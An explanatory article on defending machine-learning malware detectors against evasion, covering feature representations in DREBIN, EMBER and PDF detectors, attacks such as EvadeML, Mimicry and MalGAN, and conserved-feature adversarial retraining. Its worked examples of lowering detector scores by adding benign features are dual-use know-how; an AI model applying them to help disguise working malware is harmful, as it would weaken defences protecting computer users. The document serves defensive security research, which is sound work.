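# Robust feature representations as a defence against evasion of malware detectors

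## How learned malware detectors represent files, and what evasion is

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, running up phone charges or taking over a computer. For a long time the main defence was the signature, a pattern that an analyst extracts from a known sample and an antivirus program looks for in new files. Signatures are tedious to extract, as Li, Li and colleagues note in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey of the field, and attackers get around them by encrypting or repacking files. Machine learning automates part of the work. A learning algorithm takes many files labelled "malicious" or "benign" and infers which properties separate the two groups. The resulting detector can catch malware that no analyst has examined.

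An evasion attack changes a piece of malware so that a trained detector classifies it as benign while the malware still works. The detector classifies each file from a list of values computed from it, called the feature representation, and an attack succeeds by changing those values. One common defence, adversarial training, trains the detector on attacked samples as well as ordinary ones. Defences based on robust feature representations instead change the list itself. They replace counts with yes-or-no values, keep only features that no attack can alter without breaking the malware, merge features into groups, combine features that depend on one another, or use features that an attacker can only increase.

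### From a file to a list of numbers

A malware detector can rely on static analysis, which examines a program without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program and records what it does. Dynamic analysis is precise, but only about the few executions it observes, as Smith, Carbajal and colleagues explain in *Mind the Gap* (2020). Static analysis takes fewer resources and, as Anderson and Roth point out in *EMBER* (2018), lets a security product stop a malicious file before it runs. They also concede that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

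Smith and colleagues surveyed the features in malware datasets and found that most were syntactic, meaning they record the symbols and strings in a file but not what the program does when it runs. A legitimate messaging app and a fraudulent one both ask for permission to send texts, so that feature doesn't distinguish them. An attacker can also change a file's syntactic features without changing its behaviour by adding code that never executes.

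The path from file to numbers has stages, and Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, keep them apart: the raw file, the attributes (readable facts such as a list of permissions) and the features proper, which are numbers ready for a classifier. The function that covers the whole path is the feature mapping, written φ. In the notation of Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Z is the set of all files, X the set of possible feature lists, and

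φ: Z → X ⊆ ℝⁿ, with φ(z) = x

so that a file z becomes a list x of n numbers. The mapping loses information. Two different files can share the same x, and many lists in X belong to no working file at all.

A binary feature records only whether something is present (1) or absent (0), and a count feature records how often it occurs. If an attacker inserts fifty web addresses into a file that had none, a binary feature for "contains a web address" changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, while a count feature rises to 50.

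### DREBIN and EMBER

Every Android app contains compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares what the app needs from the phone. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector that collects eight sets of strings from these two sources. The manifest supplies hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the intents (system messages) the app listens for. The code supplies calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string becomes one binary feature, which gave roughly 545,000 features in the paper's data. Each app contains only a tiny fraction of those strings, so its feature vector is almost all zeros.

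EMBER is both a dataset and a feature set for portable executable (PE) files, the format of Windows programs. Anderson and Roth also defined eight groups of features, but most of theirs hold quantities. Some groups require software that parses the PE format. They cover file size, header fields, imported and exported functions, and the size and entropy (a measure of randomness) of each section. Other groups can be computed for any file, such as a histogram of how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, or counts of web addresses and file paths among the readable strings. Programmers can always invent new names, so a list of fixed length cannot have an entry for every name. EMBER therefore uses feature hashing, in which a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins (1,024 for imported functions), although unrelated names sometimes share a bin. The result is 2,351 numbers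 per file. Version 2 added a group on data directories, the pointers to tables inside a PE file, and *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) gives the length of the version 2 list as 2,381.

Both feature sets are old by machine-learning standards but remain in use. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) count more detectors that use the DREBIN features than use any other single Android extractor. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a ready-made classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data, although *EMBER2024* (2025) added richer Windows features and support for other file types.

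### The linear detector and its weakness to additions

DREBIN's classifier is a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Training gives each feature s a weight w_s, positive if the feature speaks for malware and negative if it speaks against. For an app x, the score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

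f(x) = Σ w_s over all features s present in x

The detector reports malware when f(x) exceeds a threshold t. The sum is quick to compute on a phone, and the largest weights show which features contributed most to it. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends texts to premium numbers, Arp and colleagues found that a text-sending call added an average of 1.12 to the sum and the permission to send texts added 0.84.

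The same simplicity makes the score easy to lower. Take a detector with the invented weights below and a threshold of 1.00.

| Feature | Weight | Original malware | After additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send texts | +0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Call that sends a text | +0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Permission to read the phone's identity | +0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Settings screen | −0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Map component | −0.35 | 0 | 1 |
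| Address of a news site | −0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.90** | **0.85** |

The original app scores 1.90, so the detector flags it. With all three benign features added, the score falls to 0.85 and the app passes, though it still has every malicious feature. Adding only two would have left the score at 1.15, above the threshold.

More generally, an attacker who may only add features can bring the score down to

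f_min(x) = f(x) + Σ w_s over all features s absent from x with w_s < 0

and the vector is safe from additions only if f_min(x) stays above t. With thousands of features in the model, the negative weights usually give the attacker plenty to draw on. Arp and colleagues acknowledged the possibility in 2014 and proposed frequent retraining and careful cleaning of the training data to limit the damage.

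Herzog and colleagues trace this weakness to spam research more than twenty years ago, when Lowd and Meek got messages past filters by adding a few "good words" typical of legitimate mail. Herzog and colleagues also show that the greater complexity of a neural network does not by itself remove the weakness, because the first layer of an ordinary network over binary features adds up learned values in the same way. Tree ensembles such as EMBER's standard model split on single features rather than adding up a value for each one, but an added feature can still send a file down a branch that ends in "benign".

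### What an attacker may change

A feature-space attack alters the list x directly. Pierazzi and colleagues describe it as a search for a change δ that makes the classifier label x + δ benign, under a set of constraints Ω on which values may change and by how much. Such attacks are convenient for researchers because they need only the numbers, but the altered list may not correspond to any program that runs.

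A problem-space attack, which some papers call a realizable attack, alters the file itself. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that its designer has to specify:

- the transformations available, for example adding content but never removing it;
- the behaviour that must survive, which in practice means passing a set of tests, since no general method can decide whether two programs behave alike;
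- plausibility, so that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it;
- robustness to preprocessing, so that a simple clean-up such as the removal of dead code does not undo the attack.

These conditions make it hard to hit a chosen target in feature space. A real edit T usually changes other features too, so the result is φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η, where η represents these side-effect features. In DREBIN's data, for example, an app that requests permission to use text messages automatically gets an entry for telephone hardware in its manifest. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

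Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack within Ω succeeds, and that a successful feature-space attack is enough if the attacker also knows edits that can produce any permitted change. A detector that withstands every feature-space attack within Ω is therefore also safe from evasion by real files, but only if Ω includes every feature change that edits to real files can produce. A successful feature-space attack proves little about deployed malware, and Herzog and colleagues treat the success rate of such attacks as a theoretical upper bound.

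Many studies consider only additive attacks, which insert content without removing any, because removal can break the malware. Li and colleagues give the example of an app that stops with an error when a permission it uses is removed from the manifest. A skilled attacker can still remove or obfuscate content, so robustness to additions does not guarantee robustness to evasion in general.

### Why a limit on the size of a change fits malware badly

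Research on evasion took much of its mathematics from image recognition, where an attack's change to the pixels, δ, must stay within a bound, ‖δ‖ ≤ δ_max. The bound is a proxy for the requirement that a person still see the same picture.

The number of features changed in a program is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Deleting one permission changes a single feature and can stop the malware from working, while adding a large block of code that never runs may change hundreds of features and leave the malware just as harmful. The two files don't have to look similar to a person. The attacker must preserve the program's function and change features only in the allowed direction. When the attacker can only add binary features, the change δ to a feature vector x must satisfy 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1 − x in every position, so a 0 may become a 1, a 1 must stay a 1, and the total number of changes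 has no fixed ceiling. Plausibility does limit how much suspicious content the attacker can add, since an app with an absurd number of permissions attracts attention, but it doesn't limit the distance between the two feature vectors.

Using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads weight more evenly over the features so that an attacker has to change more of them. They had full knowledge of both detectors and inserted code from benign apps into malicious ones. They had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but every app they managed to generate evaded both detectors. Forcing an attacker to change more features therefore gives little protection if those changes are easy to make.

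### What an attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only its outputs. Most published attacks fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues describe attackers by what they know of the training data, defence technique, feature set and learning algorithm, and by how freely they can query the detector.

The detector the attacker worked on also matters. In a direct attack, the attacker optimises against the detector under test. In a transferred attack, the attacker trains a substitute, finds changes that fool it, and then tries the modified files on the real target. Li and colleagues conclude from the literature that knowing the target's feature set is critical to the success of such transfers. A defence that changes the features may therefore stop transferred samples only because attackers don't know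 the new representation, and this benefit would disappear once they learned it.

An adaptive attack avoids that mistake because it is designed with knowledge of the defence. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge for this reason, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Samples made to evade the undefended detector are a much easier test of a defence.

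### The measures

The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malware that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

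Both standard detectors do well on files that nobody has altered to evade them. DREBIN caught 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. EMBER's baseline model reached an AUC above 0.999 and caught just over 98% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, but at 0.1% it caught about 93%, missing about one malicious file in fourteen. Both results somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. Arp and colleagues split the DREBIN data at random, which lets a detector train on apps newer than the ones it is tested on. Anderson and Roth call the EMBER dataset relatively easy because they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus engines agreed.

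For performance under attack the central measure is the robustness rate:

robustness rate = attacked malware samples still detected ÷ all attacked malware samples

Papers use several names for the robustness rate or close relatives of it. "Evasion robustness" usually means the same thing. "Robust accuracy" comes from image recognition, where it is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack. It matches the robustness rate if it covers only malware. If it also covers benign files, which attackers have no reason to disguise, it mixes in the detector's ordinary accuracy on them. "Attack success rate" is 1 minus the robustness rate, as long as both count the same samples. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) reports an attack success rate of up to 97% against detectors with DREBIN-style features, which corresponds to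 a robustness rate as low as 3%.

The choice of samples can greatly affect what a robustness rate means. Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious apps in their test set and attacked only those that the detector had caught, which was 5,330 for DREBIN's classifier and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. If a weaker attack had succeeded on half of each group, both detectors would have had a robustness rate of 50%, but DREBIN would still have caught about 45% of all the malware and Sec-SVM about 35%. Pierazzi and colleagues also excluded apps that crashed their code-analysis tool. This is reasonable for judging the idea behind the attack, but a real attacker would have to count those apps as failures. A detector that flagged every file would have a perfect robustness rate, so the rate has to be reported with clean performance, the detector's results on unaltered files.

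### A robust representation and a robust classifier

A detector is a feature mapping followed by a classifier h, so that f(z) = h(φ(z)). Either part can fail under attack, and Li and colleagues define robustness for each. Let C(x, x′) be the distance between two feature lists. A mapping has representation robustness if, for two files z and z′ that differ only slightly and do the same thing,

P( C(φ(z), φ(z′)) ≤ ε ) > 1 − η

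In words, the two lists are almost always within a small distance ε of each other, with exceptions no more frequent than η. A classifier has classification robustness if it gives the same label to any two lists within ε of each other. Malware can change a great deal and keep its function, so the survey adds a stricter property, detection robustness, which requires the same closeness between φ(z) and φ(z′) even when the files themselves are far apart.

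The invented detector from the table shows why a robust classifier cannot make up for a weak feature mapping. The malware scores 0.90 above the threshold, and adding a benign feature lowers its score by at most 0.40, so two additions lower it by at most 0.80 and cannot evade detection. If distance is the number of features that differ, the classifier is robust up to ε = 2 for this sample. But the attacker can make a third addition, because the mapping allows any number of them. Sec-SVM failed in much the same way, because its classifier was more robust but its representation still let attackers keep adding features.

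Now suppose the mapping allowed only one feature to change, but that feature carried a weight of −1.00. The representation would hardly move and the verdict would flip anyway. For a linear detector in which no single change can lower the score by more than k, a sample is safe when

k · ε < f(x) − t

Classifier design controls k, and feature design controls ε. Li and colleagues consider the features harder to design, since one can derive the tolerable ε analytically for a linear classifier.

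The definitions leave two gaps. First, a mapping that turned every file into the same list would satisfy them but detect nothing, so a robust representation must also keep the information that separates malware from benign software. Second, η is a probability, but an attacker looks for the exceptions rather than drawing files at random. A mapping that holds for 99% of possible edits may offer no protection if the attacker can find an edit in the remaining 1%.

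Not every robust design has to keep the two lists close together. Conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malware, do keep part of the list fixed. With a monotone detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature value rises, the attacker can raise the values by any amount, because no increase can bring the score back under the threshold.

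## A PDF detector with binary features in place of counts

Replacing counts with yes-or-no values is the simplest change a designer can make to a feature list, because it needs no new measurements of the file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of one PDF detector that differed only in this way. An automated attack evaded the real-valued version on 98 of 100 malicious files but never evaded the binary version. Binary features are not enough on their own to prevent evasion, however, because the same attack also defeated two other PDF detectors whose features were binary from the start.

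### How the detectors describe a PDF

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, that refer to one another. The scripts are written in JavaScript, and most attacks through PDFs use them to exploit a flaw in the program that opens the file. Finding the malicious script is hard because an attacker can scatter pieces of it through the document's text (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013, *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*). The detectors in the comparison therefore rely on other properties of the file.

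Smutz and Stavrou introduced the detector PDFRate in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012). They tested it on more than 5,000 malicious and 100,000 benign documents and reported classification rates well above 99%. The version that Tong and colleagues used computes 135 features, including the file's size and the number of JavaScript objects in it. Some features are binary, some are whole numbers and some are real numbers.

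SL2013, named after Šrndić and Laskov and the year of their paper, uses the structure of the document. Every PDF has a root object called the catalog, whose named entries lead to further objects with named entries of their own. A structural path is the sequence of names on the way from the catalog to a particular object. The number of pages, for example, is at `/Pages/Count`, and a script that runs when the file opens may be at `/OpenAction/JS`. Objects can also refer back to earlier ones, as a page does to the group it belongs to, so some routes through the file never end. SL2013 therefore takes the shortest route to each object and visits it only once.

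Šrndić and Laskov found more than nine million different paths in a collection of 658,763 PDFs and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. They ignored the labels "malicious" and "benign" when selecting paths, because selecting those that best separate the two classes would make it easy for an attacker to find benign features to add. Each remaining path became a binary feature. They had also tried counts and relative frequencies, but chose binary values for their slightly better detection of malware, not for resistance to evasion.

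On unaltered files, SL2013 caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious PDFs and raised ten false alarms on about 90,000 benign ones, although its detection rate fell to about 95% on malware collected two months later. Šrndić and Laskov expected it to resist evasion. They argued that an attacker who removes a telltale path may break the malware, and their attacks that only added features succeeded less than 0.025% of the time against some of their classifiers.

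Hidost is the successor to SL2013, and its main change to the PDF features is merging paths that mean the same thing into one feature. A PDF can nest one group of pages inside another, so both `/Pages/Kids/Resources` and `/Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources` may lead to a page's resources. The software that writes the file can also give fonts any name, and each new name creates a new path. Hidost removes the repeated parts and replaces these names with a placeholder. Its feature list for PDFs has 961 entries.

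Hidost merges paths to make evasion harder as well as to shorten the list. SL2013 has no feature for a path outside its list of 6,087, so an attacker can hide content under an unusual name. If Hidost replaces that name with the placeholder, the content falls under a feature that Hidost uses. The published version of Hidost also keeps some numerical values from the file, but Tong and colleagues tested it with binary features only.

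### What binarisation hides and what it leaves open

Earlier evaluations of PDFRate had converted all 135 features to real numbers and shifted each one so that its average was zero. *A Framework for Validating Models of Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the study by Tong and colleagues, describes a binary variant built for comparison. Each feature that was not already binary became 1 if its value was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of zero, for example, a count of fonts becomes a record of whether the file contains any fonts.

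Two hypothetical detectors both add 1.50 to a file's score if it contains JavaScript, and both report malware when the score exceeds 1.00. One subtracts 0.04 for every font and every image. The other uses binary features, and subtracts 0.30 if the file has any fonts and another 0.30 if it has any images.

| Version of the malware | Fonts | Images | Score from counts | Score from binary features |
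|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| 49 fonts added | 50 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| One image added | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.90 |

Adding 49 fonts evades the detector that counts them but doesn't affect the binary one, because the file already had a font. Adding a single image evades the binary detector, though it barely changes the score from counts. The binary detector records only whether a file contains any images, so the first image changes its score by the full weight of that feature.

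When a linear detector uses counts, an attacker can lower the score as far as they like by repeatedly adding a single feature with a negative weight. With binary features, the score cannot fall below f_min, though f_min may still be below the detection threshold.

Binarisation also makes evasion by deletion harder. If a script occurs in three places and the attacker removes two copies, a count drops from 3 to 1 but a binary feature stays at 1. To change the feature to 0, the attacker has to remove every copy, which is more likely to stop the malware from working.

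Some features may lose all their information when made binary. Every file has a size greater than zero, so with a threshold of zero the size feature would be 1 for every PDF. An attacker would then gain nothing by padding the file, but the detector could no longer use file size as evidence. Whether binarisation is worthwhile depends on how well the remaining information separates malware from benign files.

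### The EvadeML test

Xu, Qi and Evans published EvadeML, an automated black-box attack on PDF detectors, in 2016. It relies on the score the detector gives each file. EvadeML searches for an evasive variant of a malicious PDF by inserting, deleting and swapping objects, taking new material from benign PDFs. It has more freedom than an additive attack, which can only insert. EvadeML runs the variants in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a file does when it opens. A variant counts as a success only if the detector classifies it as benign and the sandbox still records malicious behaviour.

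Tong and colleagues trained their detectors on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs from the Contagio archive, an online malware collection. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files that were not in the training data. These came from a set that Xu and colleagues had selected because the sandbox reliably detected their malicious behaviour. The search for each file ran for at most 20 generations of 48 variants, or roughly a thousand attempts.

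These are the robustness rates before any adversarial training:

| Detector | Features | Robustness rate against EvadeML |
|---|---|---|
| PDFRate, real-valued | 135 | 2% |
| PDFRate, binary | 135 | 100% |
| SL2013 | 6,087 structural paths, binary | 16% |
| Hidost | 961 merged paths, binary | 2% |

Both versions of PDFRate had an AUC above 99.9% on unaltered files, so binarisation had little effect by this measure. However, the AUC can hide differences at the very low false positive rates at which a deployed detector has to operate.

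SL2013's 16% is better than its result in the original EvadeML experiments, where Xu and colleagues reported evading SL2013 with all 500 of their malicious files. Tong and colleagues found that a small implementation error had inflated this result. When they repeated the attack, it succeeded about 84% of the time.

Binary PDFRate's perfect score comes from tests on 100 files. If EvadeML could evade it with 3% of such files, it would still fail on all 100 about one time in twenty. The result is therefore consistent with a true robustness rate of about 97% or higher, for this kind of malware and this amount of searching. But sampling error cannot explain a gap between 2% and 100%.

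### Are binary features robust in themselves?

The two versions of PDFRate used the same 135 measurements, training files, learning algorithm and settings, so the change of encoding must have caused the difference in their robustness to EvadeML. Tong and colleagues described this difference as one of their greatest surprises.

Binary features are not always robust. SL2013 and Hidost also used them, and EvadeML evaded SL2013 with 84 of the 100 files and Hidost with 98. Merging equivalent paths, as Hidost does, didn't help. Hidost's designers meant it to be harder to evade than SL2013, but EvadeML evaded it more easily.

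One possible reason for the contrast between the two versions of PDFRate lies in the classifier. Both use a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to selected training files. For two feature lists x and x′ the similarity is

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the lists and γ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Tong and colleagues set γ to 0.01 for PDFRate. Suppose the malware closely resembles a malicious training file. If the attacker moves one real-valued feature 20 units away from the value in that training file, the similarity shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.01 × 20²) = exp(−4), to less than 2% of what it was. A binary feature can move by only one unit, which leaves 99% of the similarity. Even if the attacker could change all 135 binary features, about a quarter of it would remain,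 since exp(−1.35) ≈ 0.26.

An attacker may therefore be able to make a file unlike any known malware by changing very few real-valued features. SL2013 uses the same kind of kernel with γ = 0.0025, but it has 6,087 features. Changing all of them would reduce the similarity to almost nothing, so in principle an attacker can lower it much further. This calculation fits three of the four results. It doesn't explain why Hidost did worse than SL2013 with less than a sixth as many features, and the experiments did not test the mechanism.

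What the features measure may matter as much as how many there are. PDFRate's JavaScript count covers the whole file, while a structural path records an object in a particular place. Moving a script can remove one path and add another, but "contains JavaScript" remains 1. Tong and colleagues also tested a detector whose only feature was whether the file contained JavaScript, and it too withstood EvadeML. Binary PDFRate may therefore have resisted evasion because EvadeML failed to remove a few telltale features and no other feature could change enough to outweigh them.

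Merging paths could even have made some edits more effective. When many paths share one feature, adding a single object can switch that feature on, and it may have more weight than any of the separate paths did. This would be consistent with Hidost's low score, but it is conjecture. One could test it by training the same classifier on the same files with merged and unmerged paths, then comparing which features the successful variants had changed.

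### Mimicry, Reverse Mimicry and MalGAN

EvadeML's user doesn't know which features the detector computes, but Mimicry, an attack Šrndić and Laskov devised against PDFRate, assumes an attacker who knows all of them. The attacker adds content to a malicious PDF so that its features resemble those of a chosen benign file. The attack tries 30 benign files for each malicious one and keeps the best result. Tong and colleagues built a stronger version called Mimicry+.

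The original Mimicry had little effect on binary PDFRate, but Tong and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mimicry+ reduced its robustness rate to 84%. An attacker with better knowledge of the features could therefore evade the detector with about one file in six, although EvadeML had failed with all of them. The real-valued version detected only 6% of the Mimicry+ files, even after retraining on the output of EvadeML.

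Reverse Mimicry inserts malicious content into a benign PDF and requires no knowledge of the detector. Binary PDFRate caught 97% of these files. The structural detectors SL2013 and Hidost had robustness rates of only 25% and 28%, even after retraining against EvadeML.

Tong and colleagues attribute the weakness of the structural detectors to how they select features. SL2013 and Hidost keep only paths that are common in their data. The attack puts JavaScript under paths that they leave out, so the classifier cannot give it any weight. Merging paths was meant to prevent this, but it works only for the variations that its rules cover. Tong and colleagues suggest that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to harden.

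The worst results for binary features came from MalGAN, an attack that Hu and Tan built for detectors with binary inputs. The attacker knows the feature list and can query the detector repeatedly, but sees only its verdicts. A neural network learns which changes to the features turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. Tong and colleagues ran MalGAN against binary PDFRate and against the retrained versions of SL2013 and Hidost. They describe these detectors as highly vulnerable, with a robustness rate of 0% in most cases. They report this result for the detectors jointly, so it is unclear how many files binary PDFRate still caught.

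It is unclear how far MalGAN's success applies to real files. Tong and colleagues list it among their realizable attacks, but its neural network alters the feature list directly, as a feature-space attack does. EvadeML looked for a working file that evaded binary PDFRate and found none within a limited search, while MalGAN looked for combinations of zeros and ones that a classifier would accept. If such combinations exist, the detector's safety depends on how hard it is to build a PDF that produces them.

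The robustness rates were also measured on older malware. The Contagio files come from web pages dated 2010 and 2013, when attacks on PDFs mostly targeted Adobe Reader. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025), which cites SL2013, EvadeML and the 2019 comparison, proposes analysing PDFs with a language model and an intermediate representation, a simpler translated form like those compilers use for programs.

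## PDF features that an attack cannot change without breaking the malware

A PDF that attacks through JavaScript has to contain a script and something that starts it. The attacker can surround the script with harmless pages, fonts and images, but can't delete it without breaking the malware. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it on its own breaks the malicious function. They found between four and eight conserved features for each PDF detector with binary features, and used them to improve adversarial training. Hidost withstood EvadeML, the automated black-box attack, on 2 of 100 malicious files before this training and on all 100 afterwards. In a later test, however, the retrained detector flagged about one in eight benign PDFs from a newer collection.

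### What makes a feature conserved

Among SL2013's structural paths, `/OpenAction/JS` is conserved because the attack cannot start without the script at that path. An attacker can freely remove the path `/Type` because the malware works without the label it leads to.

Conserved features are not always signs of malware. Benign PDFs also contain `/Pages`, which leads to the document's pages, but Tong and colleagues count it as conserved because removing it can break the script. Conversely, some features that separate malicious from benign files well are easy to change. The author field, for example, can be good evidence only because malware writers rarely fill it in, and they could start at any time.

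### Finding conserved features in a sandbox

For each PDF in a set of malicious files, a program deletes one object at a time, repacks the rest as a new PDF and opens it in a sandbox. If the sandbox still records malicious behaviour, the path to the deleted object is not conserved. Otherwise, it becomes a candidate. When several objects share a path, the program deletes them all at once.

The program then replaces the object at each candidate path with one from a benign PDF, and removes the path from the list if the malware still works. This second test is stricter than the definition requires. The malware may need some objects to be present, regardless of their contents. The test removes the paths of these objects, even though an attacker could not set their features to 0.

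Deleting an object also removes any path that runs through it. For each path j, the program lists the other paths that disappear with it.

Malicious files differ, and a path that one file needs may be dispensable in another. To get a single list, Tong and colleagues pool the candidates from all files and count, for each path j, the number of files in which it was conserved, n_S(j), and the number in which it was not, n_O(j). They discard the path and everything that depends on it if

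n_O(j) ≥ β · n_S(j)

With β set to 3, a path that 10 files need and 29 can do without stays on the list, but it would be removed if 30 could do without it. A β above 1 favours keeping features that matter to at least some malware, but the final list may then include a path that an attacker could delete from nearly three quarters of the files that have it without breaking them.

Tong and colleagues used SL2013's list of conserved features to derive lists for the other detectors. For Hidost, they applied its rules for merging equivalent paths. For binary PDFRate, they deleted each conserved path from a file and noted which features changed from 1 to 0, then counted across files as before. The same approach should work for any PDF detector with binary features.

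| Detector | Conserved features that involve JavaScript | Other conserved features |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (8 of 6,087) | `/Names/JavaScript`, `/Names/JavaScript/Names`, `/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS`, `/OpenAction/JS` | `/Names`, `/OpenAction`, `/OpenAction/S`, `/Pages` |
| Hidost (7 of 961) | The same four paths | `/Names`, `/OpenAction`, `/Pages` |
| Binary PDFRate (4 of 135) | `count_javascript`, `count_js` | `count_page`, `count_box_other` |

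The method depends on the sandbox. If a modified file fails to run there for an unrelated reason, a path the malware doesn't need will look conserved. Malware that never runs in the sandbox can't contribute to the list.

### Why statistical selection misses them

A designer might hope to find the same features without a sandbox, by letting a learning algorithm pick the most useful ones. One standard method trains a linear classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights:

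minimise (errors on the training files) + α · Σ |w_s|

As α rises, more of the weights w_s become exactly zero, and the classifier ignores those features. Tong and colleagues tuned the penalty until SL2013 had eight features left, the same number as its conserved set. Only three of the eight were conserved, and the classifier resisted EvadeML poorly. The method also recovered three of Hidost's seven conserved features and one of binary PDFRate's four. To include every conserved feature, they had to relax the penalty until SL2013 kept 510 features, Hidost 154 and PDFRate 83.

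The penalty favours features that separate malicious from benign training files, and `/Pages` hardly separates them. Paths that tend to occur together, such as `/OpenAction` and `/OpenAction/JS`, carry much the same information, so the algorithm can drop one of them with little loss. The more basic problem is that the training files contain no evasion attempts, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which features an attacker could change.

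### A detector that uses only conserved features

The obvious way to use conserved features is to discard all the others. Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 on only its eight conserved features, and this version had a robustness rate of 100% against EvadeML.

The conserved-only detector performed too poorly for practical use, even on files that had not been modified to evade it. A detector that only checks for JavaScript flagged 4% of benign files and missed 14% of malicious ones, which attacked by other means. With its threshold set to match that 4% false alarm rate, the conserved-only detector missed 11% of malicious files. At that rate, an office that received 10,000 benign PDFs a day would have about 400 false alarms to deal with.

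The eight binary features can distinguish files only coarsely. They can form at most 50 combinations, because a path can exist only if the paths leading to it do. A tax form with a script that checks the entries may well have the same combination as malware.

### Retraining against an attack

The more successful approach keeps every feature and uses the conserved ones only during adversarial training. Tong and colleagues trained their detectors by iterative retraining, which works as follows:

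1. Train a detector on ordinary files.
2. Run an evasion attack on malicious training files.
3. Add the altered samples to the training data, labelled as malicious, and train again.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The attack in step 2 can work in either the problem space or the feature space. The problem-space version used EvadeML itself, on 40 malicious files. EvadeML began to fail noticeably only after the sixth round of retraining, and after the tenth it could no longer evade SL2013 with any of these files. On the 100 separate test files, SL2013's robustness rate rose from 16% to 96%, and the same retraining raised Hidost's rate from 2% to 98%. Performance on non-adversarial data hardly changed. However, each round requires many sandbox runs, and the detector trains only on the kinds of change that EvadeML makes.

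A feature-space attack is much cheaper because it needs no files or sandbox. It starts from the feature list x_M of a malicious file and looks for the list x that solves

minimise Q(x) = f(x) + λ · c(x_M, x)

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which is positive for files it classifies as malicious. The term c(x_M, x) = Σ |x_i − x_{M,i}|² measures how far the attack has moved from the original. For binary features, this equals the number of features changed. λ sets the penalty for each change. With λ = 0.005, the value used in most of the experiments, a change is worthwhile if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. There is no fixed limit on the number of changes.

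The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, because trying every combination of thousands of features is impossible. It keeps each change that lowers Q and stops when no single change helps. It repeats this from several random starting points, since a single run may stop at a poor solution.

An attack that freely alters the list of features extracted from a PDF can delete the malware. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested such an attack on neural networks that used Hidost's features. It evaded the networks more than 99% of the time on average. When the researchers turned 495 of the altered lists into real PDFs and required the files to remain malicious, the average success rate fell below 6%.

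### Holding the conserved features fixed

Tong and colleagues add one condition to the search:

minimise Q(x) = f(x) + λ · c(x_M, x), subject to x_i = x_{M,i} for every i in S

S is the set of conserved features. The attack may add or remove anything else, but each conserved feature must keep the value it had in the original malware.

For example, a hypothetical linear detector adds 1.80 to the score if a script runs when the file opens, subtracts 0.80 for each of three benign features, and reports malware if the total is above zero.

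| Feature list | Script | Benign features | f(x) | λ · c | Q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Best attack without the condition | 0 | 3 of 3 | −2.40 | 0.020 | −2.380 |
| Best attack with the script fixed | 1 | 3 of 3 | −0.60 | 0.015 | −0.585 |

Both attacks evade the detector, but they produce very different training samples. The unconstrained attack produces a feature list with no script and every benign feature, which is what an ordinary document looks like. Training the detector to label this list malicious makes false alarms more likely and doesn't help it catch real evasive malware, which would still have its script. The constrained attack produces a list with both the script and benign features, which is much closer to what an attacker would build.

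These are the robustness rates against EvadeML on the 100 test files:

| Retraining | SL2013 | Hidost | Binary PDFRate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| With EvadeML | 96% | 98% | Not needed |
| In feature space, nothing fixed | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| In feature space, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% | 100% |
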